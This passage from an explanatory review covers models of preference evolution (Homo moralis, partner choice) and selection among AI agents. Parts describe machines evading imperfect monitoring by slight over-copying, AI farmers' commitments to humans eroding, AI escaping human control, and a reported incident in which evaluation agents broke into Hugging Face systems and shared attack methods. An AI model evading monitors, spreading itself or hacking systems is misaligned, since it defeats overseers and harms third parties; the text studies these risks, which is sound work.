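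Where faking a sign would otherwise be profitable, the sign stays believable if faking it lowers an agent's payoff by more than the gain from success multiplied by the chance of success. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mimic that always succeeds gains 2 per meeting, so faking must lower its payoff by more than 2. In the duopoly, a realist gains only 0.07 by passing for an optimist, so a much smaller loss would deter complete pretense.

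The penalty also has to fall on mimics rather than on everyone who displays the signal. Suppose conditional cooperators wore a badge that lowered any wearer's payoff by 1. Cooperators would earn 2 and mimics with the badge would earn 4, so the mimics would still be 2 ahead. In the model of displayed optimism, only people who misrepresent themselves bear the penalty. Frank's blush would work the same way if suppressing it slowed a liar's reactions while an honest person had nothing to suppress. Each real expression would have to be tested for this property.

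Past conduct can be harder to fake than a facial expression, because faking it means acting as the real type would. Suppose a realist on the lake wants her neighbor, also a realist, to treat her as an optimist, and he judges her only by how much she fished in earlier seasons. She has to put in 4.28 each season, as an optimist with a bias of 0.53 would. Her neighbor cuts back to 3.93, and she earns 16.07, the same as the optimist would. She can do better only in the last season, when she can ease off to 4.02 and earn 16.14.

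## Meeting one's own kind: partly moral preferences

Hidden preferences protect payoff maximizers only if agents meet at random. Under assortative matching, where agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, other types can earn more than payoff maximizers.

Agents can meet their own type without looking for it. Siblings, neighbors and former schoolmates often deal with each other, and often got their preferences from the same source. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) builds a model of preference evolution around this fact.

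### How often a rare type meets itself

Their index of assortativity, written σ here, is the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a mutant meets a resident, as mutants become very rare. Residents then nearly always meet each other, so σ is the chance that a mutant's partner is also a mutant. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if each type meets only itself.

Suppose each child copies the preference of one parent, picked at random. If a child has a rare preference, almost certainly only one of her parents has it. Her brother has an even chance of having copied that parent, so σ is 1/2 for full siblings. For half-siblings it is 1/4. If children copy a parent only 80 percent of the time and otherwise copy a random adult, σ for full siblings drops to 0.32, because the family tie matters only when both siblings have copied a parent.

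The same calculation applies to culturally transmitted values. If each school teaches its own business values and 30 percent of graduates go into business with a schoolmate, σ among business partners is 0.3.

### The preference that matches the index

Alger and Weibull place almost no restriction on which preferences can arise, but one family stands out. An agent in this family who takes action x while the other takes action y has a subjective utility of

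(1 − k)·payoff(x, y) + k·payoff(x, x).

The first term is the agent's own material payoff, given what the other actually does. The second is what the agent would earn if the other did the same. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 maximizes its own material payoff, and one with k = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule to act only as one could will everyone to act. Alger and Weibull call all such agents *Homo moralis*.

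Their theorem says that selection favors the degree of morality that equals the index of assortativity. To see why, imagine that all residents choose x and a rare mutant chooses z. The mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so it earns an average of

(1 − σ)·payoff(z, x) + σ·payoff(z, z).

This is the utility of *Homo moralis* with k = σ. Residents with this utility already choose the action that maximizes it, without needing to know that mutants exist, so a rare mutant can do no better than choose the same action.

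Suppose that the two fishers on the lake are always siblings and can't see each other's preferences. Payoff maximizers each put in 4 and earn 16. A few newcomers who always put in 3.64 earn 15.87 when paired with a payoff maximizer and 16.53 when paired with each other. Half their pairings are with each other, so they average 16.20 and spread.

A population with k = 1/2 chooses an effort of 3.64. Payoff maximizers who enter that population choose 4.04. They earn 16.73 when they meet a resident but only 15.92 when they meet each other, for an average of 16.32. Residents earn 16.53, so the payoff maximizers don't spread. In the same lake, selection favored spite when meetings were random and preferences were visible.

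### What this means for payoff maximizers

The theorem shows that *Homo moralis* with k = σ is evolutionarily stable against every type that would act differently as a rare mutant, provided that *Homo moralis* always has a unique best reply. It also shows that if for every action there is some possible type that always takes it, then any preference that leads a population to settle on a single action, other than one *Homo moralis* would settle on, is unstable. Both results cover only types that behave differently from *Homo moralis*, so other preferences that produce the same behavior can survive too.

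Payoff maximizers are safe if σ is zero, or if nobody's payoff depends on what others do. Alger and Weibull conclude that natural selection eliminates them in all other situations, but their formal result is narrower. It requires, among other things, diminishing returns to an agent's own action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 doesn't meet that condition. There, *Homo moralis* cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. Setting k equal to σ gives:

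| Index of assortativity | Chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 2.10 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 2.56 |
| 2/3 or more | 100% | 3.00 |

Up to an index of 1/4, partly moral agents defect just as payoff maximizers do, and selection has nothing to act on.

Assortative matching can also move a population out of a bad equilibrium that would otherwise be stable when preferences are hidden. In the stag hunt, rare stag hunters among hare hunters meet each other with probability σ. They get 5 when they do and nothing otherwise, so they earn 5σ on average, which is more than the hare hunters' 3 if σ is above 60 percent.

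Alger and Weibull expect the same person to show different degrees of morality with relatives and with strangers, and less in a large anonymous market than within an extended family.

### Giving to a brother

Suppose two people can each give up 1 to provide the other with 3. For *Homo moralis*, giving subtracts 1 for certain and adds 3, weighted by k, for the imagined case where the other does the same. She gives if 3k is greater than 1, so k must exceed 1/3. Her choice doesn't depend on what the other person actually does.

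The biologist William Hamilton's rule has the same form: help for relatives evolves if the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. Relatedness, like σ, is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Full siblings should therefore give, since 3 × 1/2 is more than 1, and half-siblings should not. If all full siblings give, each earns 2. A rare sibling who keeps everything gets 3 from a giver half the time and nothing from its own kind the other half, for an average of 1.5.

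Hamilton's rule concerns which traits spread, whereas k describes what a person wants. The two are linked because a gene for helping siblings gains when the sibling carries a copy of it, and *Homo moralis* chooses as if her sibling might be a copy of her. Theodore Bergstrom had already found in 1995 that selection among siblings can favor strategies that look "semi-Kantian."

The giving game can't determine k exactly. Among full siblings, people with k = 0.4 make the same choices as people with k = 0.5, so they earn the same. Selection can distinguish between them only when choices vary by degree, as effort on the lake does.

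### Not the same as altruism

An altruist who adds a fraction of the other's payoff to her own also gives once that fraction exceeds 1/3. On the lake, two altruists with a fraction of 1/2 also put in 3.64 each. The altruist and *Homo moralis* behave differently when the other person does something unexpected. If her neighbor puts in 5, the altruist cuts back to 3.13, because her fishing now hurts him more. *Homo moralis* with k = 1/2 cuts back only to 3.5, because she is partly concerned with the right amount for both of them, which doesn't depend on what he does.

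Alger and Weibull give a sharper example, which Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. Suppose two people meet at a narrow bridge, where each can push ahead or wait. If one pushes ahead and the other waits, they get 2 and 1. If both push ahead, each gets, say, 0.5, and if both wait, neither gets anything. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone always pushes ahead. An altruist waits, because that raises the total from 1 to 3. A payoff maximizer also waits, because 1 is better than 0.5. A visitor with k = 1 does what would be best if both did the same, so she pushes ahead 60 percent of the time. She averages 0.7 and the local person 1.1, so both would have been better off if she had waited.

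Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, insist that k is a preference and not a belief. *Homo moralis* knows that others will do as they please and ranks her options by a thought experiment, although the description above makes her sound as if she wrongly expects others to copy her. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes, however, that the mathematical effect is similar to that of "magical thinking," the false belief that one's own action affects what the other person does.

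The motive isn't a fixed taste for good deeds either. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, consumers decide whether to buy goods that harm the environment, and a more moral consumer gives more weight to the harm. If a tax equals the harm, and consumers know that the revenue comes back to them, everyone with k below 1 buys exactly what a payoff maximizer would. If others also bought the good, the extra revenue would make up for the extra harm, so a moral consumer has no moral reason to buy less.

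### When agents choose their partners

Alger and Weibull take σ as given, but people also choose whom to deal with. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu let preferences determine who pairs with whom as well as how they play. A pairing is stable if each partner wants to keep to their agreement and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Agreements can include a coin toss to decide who does what.

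In one example, the payoffs are like those of an unpleasant job. If one partner does it, she gets 2 and the other gets 8. If neither does it, each gets 3. Payoff maximizers never do the job, so they earn 3 each. People who care only about the pair's total are willing to do it every time, so a more selfish partner can take the 8 in every meeting.

Wang and Wu find two kinds of preference that avoid both problems when types are visible:

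- A *morally constrained selfish* agent values its own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as high as possible.
- A *parochial efficient* agent values the pair's total, but only when its partner is of its own type.

Agents of the first kind do the job when it's their turn, and if they get less than half the total, they leave and take turns with each other. Agents of the second kind stay among themselves, so whatever one gives up goes to another of the same kind. Both kinds average 5, and no rival can average more against them, whatever its share of the population. If an agent instead mixes the two motives by adding a fixed fraction of its partner's payoff to its own, then for any fraction below one there is some game in which a rival does better.

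These agents also differ from *Homo moralis* in what they count as right. *Homo moralis* imagines both people doing the same thing, whereas Wang and Wu's agents can divide the work.

Hidden types make it harder to leave a bad partner. In another example, the person who does the job gets 2 and the one who refuses gets 4, but if both refuse they get nothing. Suppose some morally constrained selfish agents always do the job while their partners refuse. Two of these agents could leave their partners and take turns with each other, which would give each an average of 3. But other people who look the same might accept the offer and then always refuse to do the job. If a fraction q of the people who look like the agent's own type really are, leaving gives the agent an average of 1 + 2q. That is less than 2 whenever q is below one half, so the agent stays, even though its partner gets twice as much.

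A parochial agent leaves anyway, because it gets no utility from a partner of another type and any chance of finding its own kind is an improvement. Wang and Wu prove that this preference does at least as well as any rival in every game they consider, even when types are hidden. The 2025 version of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* describes the contrast in terms of in-group bias. Some extra liking for one's own type, combined with a concern for efficiency, is enough when types are visible, but when they are hidden, an agent may need to care only about its own type.

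The proof concerns the pairings that remain once nobody wants to leave, and it doesn't model how people reach them. Wang and Wu suggest that each departure could reveal something about who left, if others can see how those people behave afterwards. Until then, a parochial agent that leaves for a lookalike may lose material payoff to an exploiter, and the comparison of payoffs omits these losses. Institutions could do some of the sorting instead. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites models in which people with unobservable preferences separate themselves by choosing different groups or arrangements.

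### Looking for the motive in experiments

Simple giving experiments can't show whether people have Kantian motives. In one that Alger and Weibull cite, two people each started with 15, and any amount that one sent to the other was tripled. About 63 percent of subjects sent something. Alger and Weibull calculate that *Homo moralis* would do so only if k exceeded 1/3. But van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, show that altruists face the same trade-off in such games, so either motive could explain the choices.

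Games in which one player moves first are more useful. Subjects choose what they would do in each role, and *Homo moralis* considers how well her whole plan would perform if the other player used it too. Researchers also have to ask subjects what they expect others to do, because a generous choice may reflect optimism about the other player.

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, did this with 96 students in Zürich. Each student chose a first move and a response to each possible first move by the other player. About 38 percent responded to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection, while 47 percent always responded with defection. Miettinen and colleagues then counted how many subjects' choices each theory could account for, given the subjects' stated beliefs:

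| Theory | Share of behavior it can account for |
|---|---|
| Payoff maximization | 28% |
| Altruism | 44% |
| Aversion to inequality | 60% |
| Concern for total welfare that depends on who is ahead | 82% |
| Reciprocity | 83% |
| *Homo moralis* | 83% |

*Homo moralis* has one adjustable parameter, while the two theories that do about as well have two and three. A theory can also score well by allowing almost any behavior, so Miettinen and colleagues ran eight more comparisons that corrected for this or for the number of parameters. The welfare and reciprocity theories were among the best overall, though *Homo moralis* or inequality aversion did better in some comparisons. Each person played only one game, so the data can't identify which motive is at work.

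The subjects' beliefs were also biased toward their own behavior. Those who returned cooperation thought that 67 percent of others would do so too, while those who always defected thought 35 percent would. The true figure was 47 percent. If the subjects had not stated their beliefs, some of this projection could have been mistaken for a Kantian motive.

Van Leeuwen and Alger collected much more data on each person. In the Tilburg experiment that also provided the estimates of ultimatum rejections, each subject played a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, in six versions each. In the 2023 version of the study, they find that a model with two or three types of people describes the subjects well. Every type has some Kantian concern, combined with a dislike of being behind, a dislike of being ahead, or both. Adding reciprocity to the model barely changes the estimated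 Kantian concern, but it changes the estimated attitudes to being ahead or behind.

The Kantian finding also changed less between drafts than the finding about spite. In the 2021 draft, one of two types was described as spiteful, meaning that it disliked being behind and liked being ahead, but in the 2023 draft that type only disliked being behind. The 2021 draft also reports that including the Kantian concern improved predictions of choices the researchers had not used to fit the model, about as much as including established motives such as altruism and reciprocity did.

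Even so, *Homo moralis* can't fully explain how people behave. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) argues that if payoffs are sums of money, this preference depends only on monetary outcomes, so it can't explain several regularities in which people respond to something else.

None of these experiments measured how often the subjects meet their own type in ordinary life, so they can't test whether k equals σ. Alger and Weibull suggest comparing groups from different cultures and social backgrounds. They also expect that people who are randomly matched with strangers for long enough in a laboratory will drift toward payoff maximization. Wang and Wu propose letting subjects talk and choose their own partners, then measuring how much they care about the total payoff with a current partner and with someone else. A parochial person would care more about the total payoff with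 the partner.

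## Populations of AI agents that grow by their own success

The people in the earlier models spread their preferences through children, imitators or market share. An AI system might spread its goals more directly, by building or paying for machines that run copies of its software. Two economic models describe what selection would then favor. In both, an agent's material payoff is the number of copies it leaves. The payoff to humans is separate and affects the agent's payoff only if someone makes the agent's growth depend on it.

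### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe an economy in which firms use hardware and electricity to produce output. Each unit of output can become either a consumption good or a new machine, and production uses up the old machines. The software on each machine determines the split. A machine of type h first makes up to h copies of itself, including its software, and turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug it.

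In an invented example, there are 1,000 units of electricity, and a machine with e units produces 9e/(1 + e) units of output. The best plan for consumers, which machines with h = 1 follow exactly, is to run 2,000 machines on half a unit each. Each machine then produces 3 units. One unit replaces the machine, and people consume the other two, or 4,000 in all.

Now a copying error creates a few machines with h = 1.2. With the same electricity, each makes 1.2 copies of itself and 1.8 consumption goods. The efficient machines only replace themselves, while the new type grows by 20 percent per round. After 20 rounds, each of the original faulty machines has about 38 descendants.

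### What prices can correct

If buyers can read a machine's software, different types can sell at different prices. Suppose efficient machines sell for 1 and machines with a higher h sell for nothing. Running a faulty machine on half a unit of electricity, at 4 per unit, costs 2. The firm would earn only 1.8 from the consumption goods, because nobody will pay for the copies. It would lose 0.2, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the type dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these support an efficient equilibrium that no other type can invade.

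Transparency doesn't stop the faulty type from spreading unless the types also sell at different prices. If every type sold for 1, firms would earn the same from making machines as from making consumption goods, and the faulty type would spread even though everyone could recognize it.

If buyers can't tell the types apart, all machines sell at one price and get the same electricity, so the faulty type invades. In the only equilibrium that is then stable, machines produce nothing but machines, so consumption is zero. In the example, this equilibrium has 8,000 machines, each running on an eighth of a unit of electricity and producing just enough to replace itself. A machine with h = 0.5 would make some consumption goods, but it would leave half as many copies as the others and disappear.

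### Why almost transparent is not enough

The main theorem concerns the cases in between. Before buying a machine, the buyer sees how many copies its maker produced, plus a random error between −a and a. Efficient machines make one copy each, so any signal up to 1 + a looks normal. In the worst case for an invader, firms scrap its copies whenever the signal is higher, so its growth factor is h times the probability of a normal signal.

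Suppose a is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer toward the limits:

| Copies made (h) | Chance of detection | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.550 |

A machine that makes 5 percent too many copies dies out, but one that makes 1 percent too many spreads. The machine's advantage grows in proportion to the excess, while the chance of detection grows with its square, so a machine with a small enough excess always spreads. Ely and Szentes prove this for any a above zero. The efficient equilibrium is unstable however accurate the monitoring is, and only the equilibrium with zero consumption is stable.

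Better monitoring does slow invaders down. In this example, if firms scrap every suspicious copy, the most successful invader needs about 140 rounds to double its numbers. If a falls to 0.01, the invader needs about 14,000 rounds. The theorem compares equilibria and doesn't describe how, or how fast, an economy would move between them.

It also assumes that the density of errors changes continuously, so it falls to zero at the limits. If all errors up to a sharp limit were equally likely, the chance of detection would rise in proportion to the excess. Firms that never ran a suspicious machine could then keep the invaders out when *a* is below one half.

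These machines follow fixed production rules and don't maximize anything. But the rule that survives is to turn all output into copies, which is what a machine trying to maximize its copies would do. This resembles the earlier finding that payoff maximizers do well when nobody can see preferences. A machine that limits its own copying gains from that restraint only if buyers can see the restraint and reward the machine with electricity.

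### Farmers who share their beer

Humans keep control of the electricity in that model. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, takes away all human control after the start and asks whether AI agents could keep each other generous toward humans. His agents are farmers, each governed by a constitution, which is a short list of written principles. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent plants a crop, either barley or hops.
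2. Barley farmers and hops farmers meet in random pairs. Each sees the other's constitution and accepts or refuses to trade. If both accept, they make beer.
3. Each agent sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

Some farms then die, and agents win the replacements in proportion to what they invested. The new farms inherit the winner's constitution.

In the mathematical version, an agent chooses s to maximize

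log(1 − s) + α log s,

where α measures its concern for humans. The solution is s = α/(1 + α), so an agent with α = 1 gives away half its beer and one with α = 0 gives nothing.

A farm gains nothing from the beer it sends to humans. An agent therefore maximizes its payoff in this model by trading with everyone and sharing nothing, and sharing is a distortion that can survive only if other agents respond to it. Chassang notes that conditions are harsher here than in models of human altruism. In those models cooperation at least helps the cooperative group grow, whereas here a group of sharing farmers has less to invest than a selfish one.

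### Four constitutions

Suppose agents who share give away half. Simple altruists share and trade with anyone. A selfish agent among them invests twice as much and wins twice as many new farms, so altruism disappears.

Altruistic enforcers share and refuse to trade with agents who don't, so a lone selfish agent has no partners. But as long as everyone shares, an agent that drops the refusal rule does just as well as one that keeps it, so lenient altruists, who trade with anyone, can accumulate by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, a selfish newcomer finds enough partners to invest more than the sharers do. A further rule against trading with lenient altruists has the same weakness, because agents can drop that rule without loss.

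Altruistic norm enforcers refuse to trade with any partner whose constitution is weaker than their own. This rule is recursive because a constitution without it counts as weaker. Rare mutants can then trade only with each other. Chassang proves that a very large population of norm enforcers returns to its original state after any small invasion.

A large invasion is another matter. If one third of the population is selfish, norm enforcers complete two thirds of their trades and invest half the beer, while selfish agents complete one third and invest all of it. The two types grow equally fast at that point, and above it the selfish type wins. To take over a selfish population, norm enforcers would have to exceed two thirds. In a finite population where mutations keep arising, the slide into selfishness is therefore much likelier than the climb back. If mutations are rare and equally likely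 in both directions, the fraction of time that N agents spend as norm enforcers approaches

(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹].

With ten agents and s = 0.5, that is 0.2 percent.

But the slide may take a very long time. Chassang's formulas imply that one selfish mutant among 99 norm enforcers has about four chances in a billion billion of taking over. The danger is more immediate when many agents change at once.

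Pragmatic norm enforcers behave like selfish agents while they are rare. They refuse outsiders only once they make up at least half the population, and share with humans only above a higher threshold, which must be at least two thirds if they eventually share half. With these thresholds, they never grow more slowly than selfish agents. As mutations become rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. Chassang proves this for two types, with mutations equally likely in both directions, and finds numerically that pragmatic enforcement is also much more resilient than the other rules when simple altruists are present. The drawback is that humans get nothing from pragmatic agents until those agents reach the sharing threshold, which he sets at 85 percent in the numerical calculation.

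In the worst outcomes for humans in these two models, where consumption falls to zero or the supply of beer stops, selection has favored agents whose behavior exactly serves their own growth. This differs from the duopoly, where selection eliminated payoff maximizers. Humans would want the distorted agents, such as a machine that stops at one copy or a farmer that gives beer away.

### Simulations with language models

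Chassang also used gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI language model, to make the farmers' decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. In every round, 40 farms changed hands, and each farm had a 25 percent chance of having one of its principles rewritten from scratch by the model. Every farm then revised its constitution to record what it had learned, such as which seeds grew well.

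| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruism | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcement | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Altruistic norm enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The recursive rule raised the share of beer that humans received but barely changed the amount, because the many refused trades reduced the total. The pragmatic constitution delivered about a quarter more beer than either of the other enforcement rules, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

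Sharing declined under every constitution. It fell to about 6 percent in the last 20 rounds under the first three, but stayed higher throughout under the pragmatic one. Agents rarely became purely selfish at once. Their commitments to humans gradually weakened, gained conditions or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth. Ten runs per constitution with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, the pragmatic constitution always did best, but the recursive rule did worse than ordinary enforcement in one of two versions.

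The pragmatic constitution in the simulations differs slightly from the one in the theorem. An agent that follows it never stops sharing, and returns 50 percent when the trading partner is committed to sharing and 30 percent otherwise. It applies its full trading restrictions only if farms returned more than 40 percent on average in the previous round. The simulations therefore support the general idea of enforcing a norm when it is common, but don't test the theorem directly.

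They also mix two causes of decline. Selection favors farms that share less, since those win more farms, and the constant rewriting can weaken a commitment to humans even without selection.

### Separating selection from rewriting

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When agents went bankrupt, new ones replaced them, using altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. One market fined wrong answers. Another charged for each token (piece of text) an agent produced but didn't penalize mistakes. In a third condition, the experimenters removed and copied agents at random.

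Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market that fined mistakes, but fell from 37 to 10 percent in the one that charged for text, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. When agents were replaced at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, though this wasn't statistically significant over ten runs. Rewriting alone seems, if anything, to have improved accuracy, so the fall came from selection. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming to earn more.

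### Helping humans as insurance

Selection for growth can favor AI systems that help humans. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), the running copies of an AI system share software and infrastructure, so one fault can hit them all at once. If humans prefer to restore the copies that helped them, helpfulness makes the lineage more likely to survive such a fault.

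Suppose that in a normal period each copy that works only for itself leaves 2 successors, and each copy that helps humans leaves 1.5. In one period out of ten, a fault disables every copy, and humans restore only the helpful ones. A lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first fault. In the long run, an entirely helpful lineage grows by 44 percent per period, while the fastest-growing lineage, in which 40 percent of copies are helpful, grows by 55 percent.

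The insurance is worth less if humans often restore the wrong copies or the AI learns to restore itself. Lo and Zhao add that people may stop choosing carefully, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits of better-behaved AI. Even when selection favors some help, that help may be too little for humans to survive.

### Do AI systems undergo selection at all?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will meet biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. He expects this to produce selfish AI, meaning AI whose behavior spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, a company might tell its AI agent not to get caught breaking the law, rather than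 not to break it. That agent has more options than a law-abiding one, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), reply that knowing a population meets Lewontin's conditions does little to help us predict which traits will spread. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI will evolve, and then a narrower one, blind selection, to predict that it will become selfish. They consider today's AI domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

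Hendrycks had already argued that the distinction matters little in practice. People who select AI systems under competitive pressure often can't choose the traits they would like, because a rival may adopt a more effective but less scrupulous system. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for accidents. But an AI system's slight bias toward its own spread may go unnoticed, unlike a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is more opaque than aircraft, but point out that breeders tamed animals without understanding genetics.

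Boudry and Friederich also say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without designers reacting. Ely and Szentes's model supplies a possible one. Its firms select machines by price and by access to electricity, but still miss small increases in self-copying. However, its machines install their own software in their successors without a developer checking it, so people have already lost part of the control that defines domestication. Chassang's farmers have escaped that control altogether. Boudry and Friederich call such an escape "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous.

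*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) draws a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Most AI development today looks more like breeding. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most obvious selection pressure on the most powerful systems is gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of a model to score better on a training objective. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI sycophantic rather than domineering. Human control could loosen as AI systems do more to design their successors, although *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects people to keep deciding, at least at first, which systems get computing resources.

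An incident in 2026 falls between the two scenarios. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang finds no sign in the official reports that the agents made full copies of themselves. But they set up a message board, where later agents picked up earlier ones' attack methods and mistaken beliefs about how OpenAI would score their task. Chassang's model of whole farms leaves out this form of inheritance, in which ideas spread from agent to agent.

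## Choosing an AI or a learning program to act for you

Most AI systems spread because people choose to use them, not because they copy themselves. Someone who sends an AI agent to trade or negotiate is in much the same position as the owner who hires a manager. She might likewise earn more with an agent whose goal differs from her own. She might also gain from an agent with fewer options than she has.

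### An AI that cannot defect

Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu study an agent with fewer options in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. Strangers meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Each chooses an AI to act for them, either an ordinary one that does whatever its user would want in the circumstances or a "moral" one that can only cooperate. Both are free, and each player sees which AI the other has chosen before anyone acts.

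Nobody can see the users' own preferences. Some users are selfish and maximize their own material payoff. The others are conditional cooperators, who get a subjective bonus of 3 from mutual cooperation and so value it at 6.

Without the moral AI, a conditional cooperator has to guess what a stranger will do. If the stranger cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q to her and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), so she cooperates only if q is at least one half. Selfish people always defect, so if conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everyone defects and earns 1.

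People who meet the moral AI don't have to guess what it will do. When the first conditional cooperator to adopt one meets another conditional cooperator, the two now cooperate, an outcome she values at 6, compared with 1 without the AI. When she meets a selfish person, she gets 0 instead of 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, adopting the AI is worthwhile when 5x is greater than 1 − x, so x must exceed one sixth.

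Only some conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. A moral AI cooperates with everyone, so a conditional cooperator who meets one gets mutual cooperation whichever AI she uses. She gains from adopting only when she meets a conditional cooperator with an ordinary AI, and such meetings become rarer as more people adopt. If 40 percent of the population are conditional cooperators, adoption stops when 70 percent of them have the moral AI. Selfish people don't adopt it, because they get no bonus from mutual cooperation and would lose the chance to exploit other people's moral AIs.

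### Why the demand disappears

A selfish person with an ordinary AI earns 5 from every moral AI she meets. Ao and Wu's formulas give these material payoffs:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

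In the first row, conditional cooperators earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI. But selfish people gain even more from it, so selection reduces the share of conditional cooperators. Those who remain are less likely to meet each other, so they have less reason to adopt the moral AI. When their share falls to one sixth, nobody uses it, everyone defects, and selection stops.

A population that starts with 40 percent conditional cooperators therefore ends up with about 17 percent. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 percent, because everyone would have defected and both types would have earned the same. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating." Starting with more conditional cooperators doesn't help, since selfish people earn more in every equilibrium where conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population.

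The moral AI prevents mimicry, because a selfish person can display one only by giving up the ability to defect. But she can exploit the AI's users instead, since it makes them cooperate unconditionally. Defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators even when preferences are visible.

Hendrycks expects constrained AI to lose to less scrupulous rivals because it has fewer options. In this model, the constraint initially attracts users, and the AI loses them later because it benefits people who don't use it. Losing them takes time because people's preferences have to change. AI companies replace their AI systems every few months, so a developer could probably offer a less exploitable product long before selection had much effect on its customers.

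### Imperfect commitments

Suppose each player sees the other's AI only with some probability. A conditional cooperator then gains less from adopting the moral AI, because it can't reassure players who don't see it. If others see it 80 percent of the time, adoption ends when the share of conditional cooperators falls to 21 percent, and if they see it half the time, adoption ends at 33 percent. More conditional cooperators therefore survive when the AI is harder to see. In most of the earlier models, distorted preferences survived because others could see them. In this model the preference stays hidden, and others see an offer to cooperate with anyone.

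A constraint that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI fails 20 percent of the time and leaves its user free to choose. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with it, because an 80 percent chance of cooperation is well above the 50 percent they need. When the AI fails, its user can defect against people who would have exploited her. This makes the AI more attractive, so people go on using it until only 14 percent of the population are conditional cooperators.

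The right to refuse a partner could stop the decline. Ao and Wu let each player walk away after seeing the other's AI, in which case both get a payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise they would have no partners. Everyone earns 3, so selection favors no type over another.

The same rules also allow worse equilibria. Suppose walking away gives each player 0.5 and 12 percent of the population are conditional cooperators. In one equilibrium, conditional cooperators all use the moral AI, selfish people use ordinary AIs, and each group deals only with its own members. The conditional cooperators then average 0.80 and the selfish 0.94, because the conditional cooperators so often end up without a partner. Selection now works against them at a share where nobody would have used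 the moral AI if players could not refuse a partner.

Conditional cooperators can't earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium, whether or not people can refuse partners. A selfish person can choose the same AI and accept the same partners as a conditional cooperator, then defect whenever she is free to. Refusal can therefore protect the remaining conditional cooperators, but it can't restore their numbers.

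### Programs that read each other

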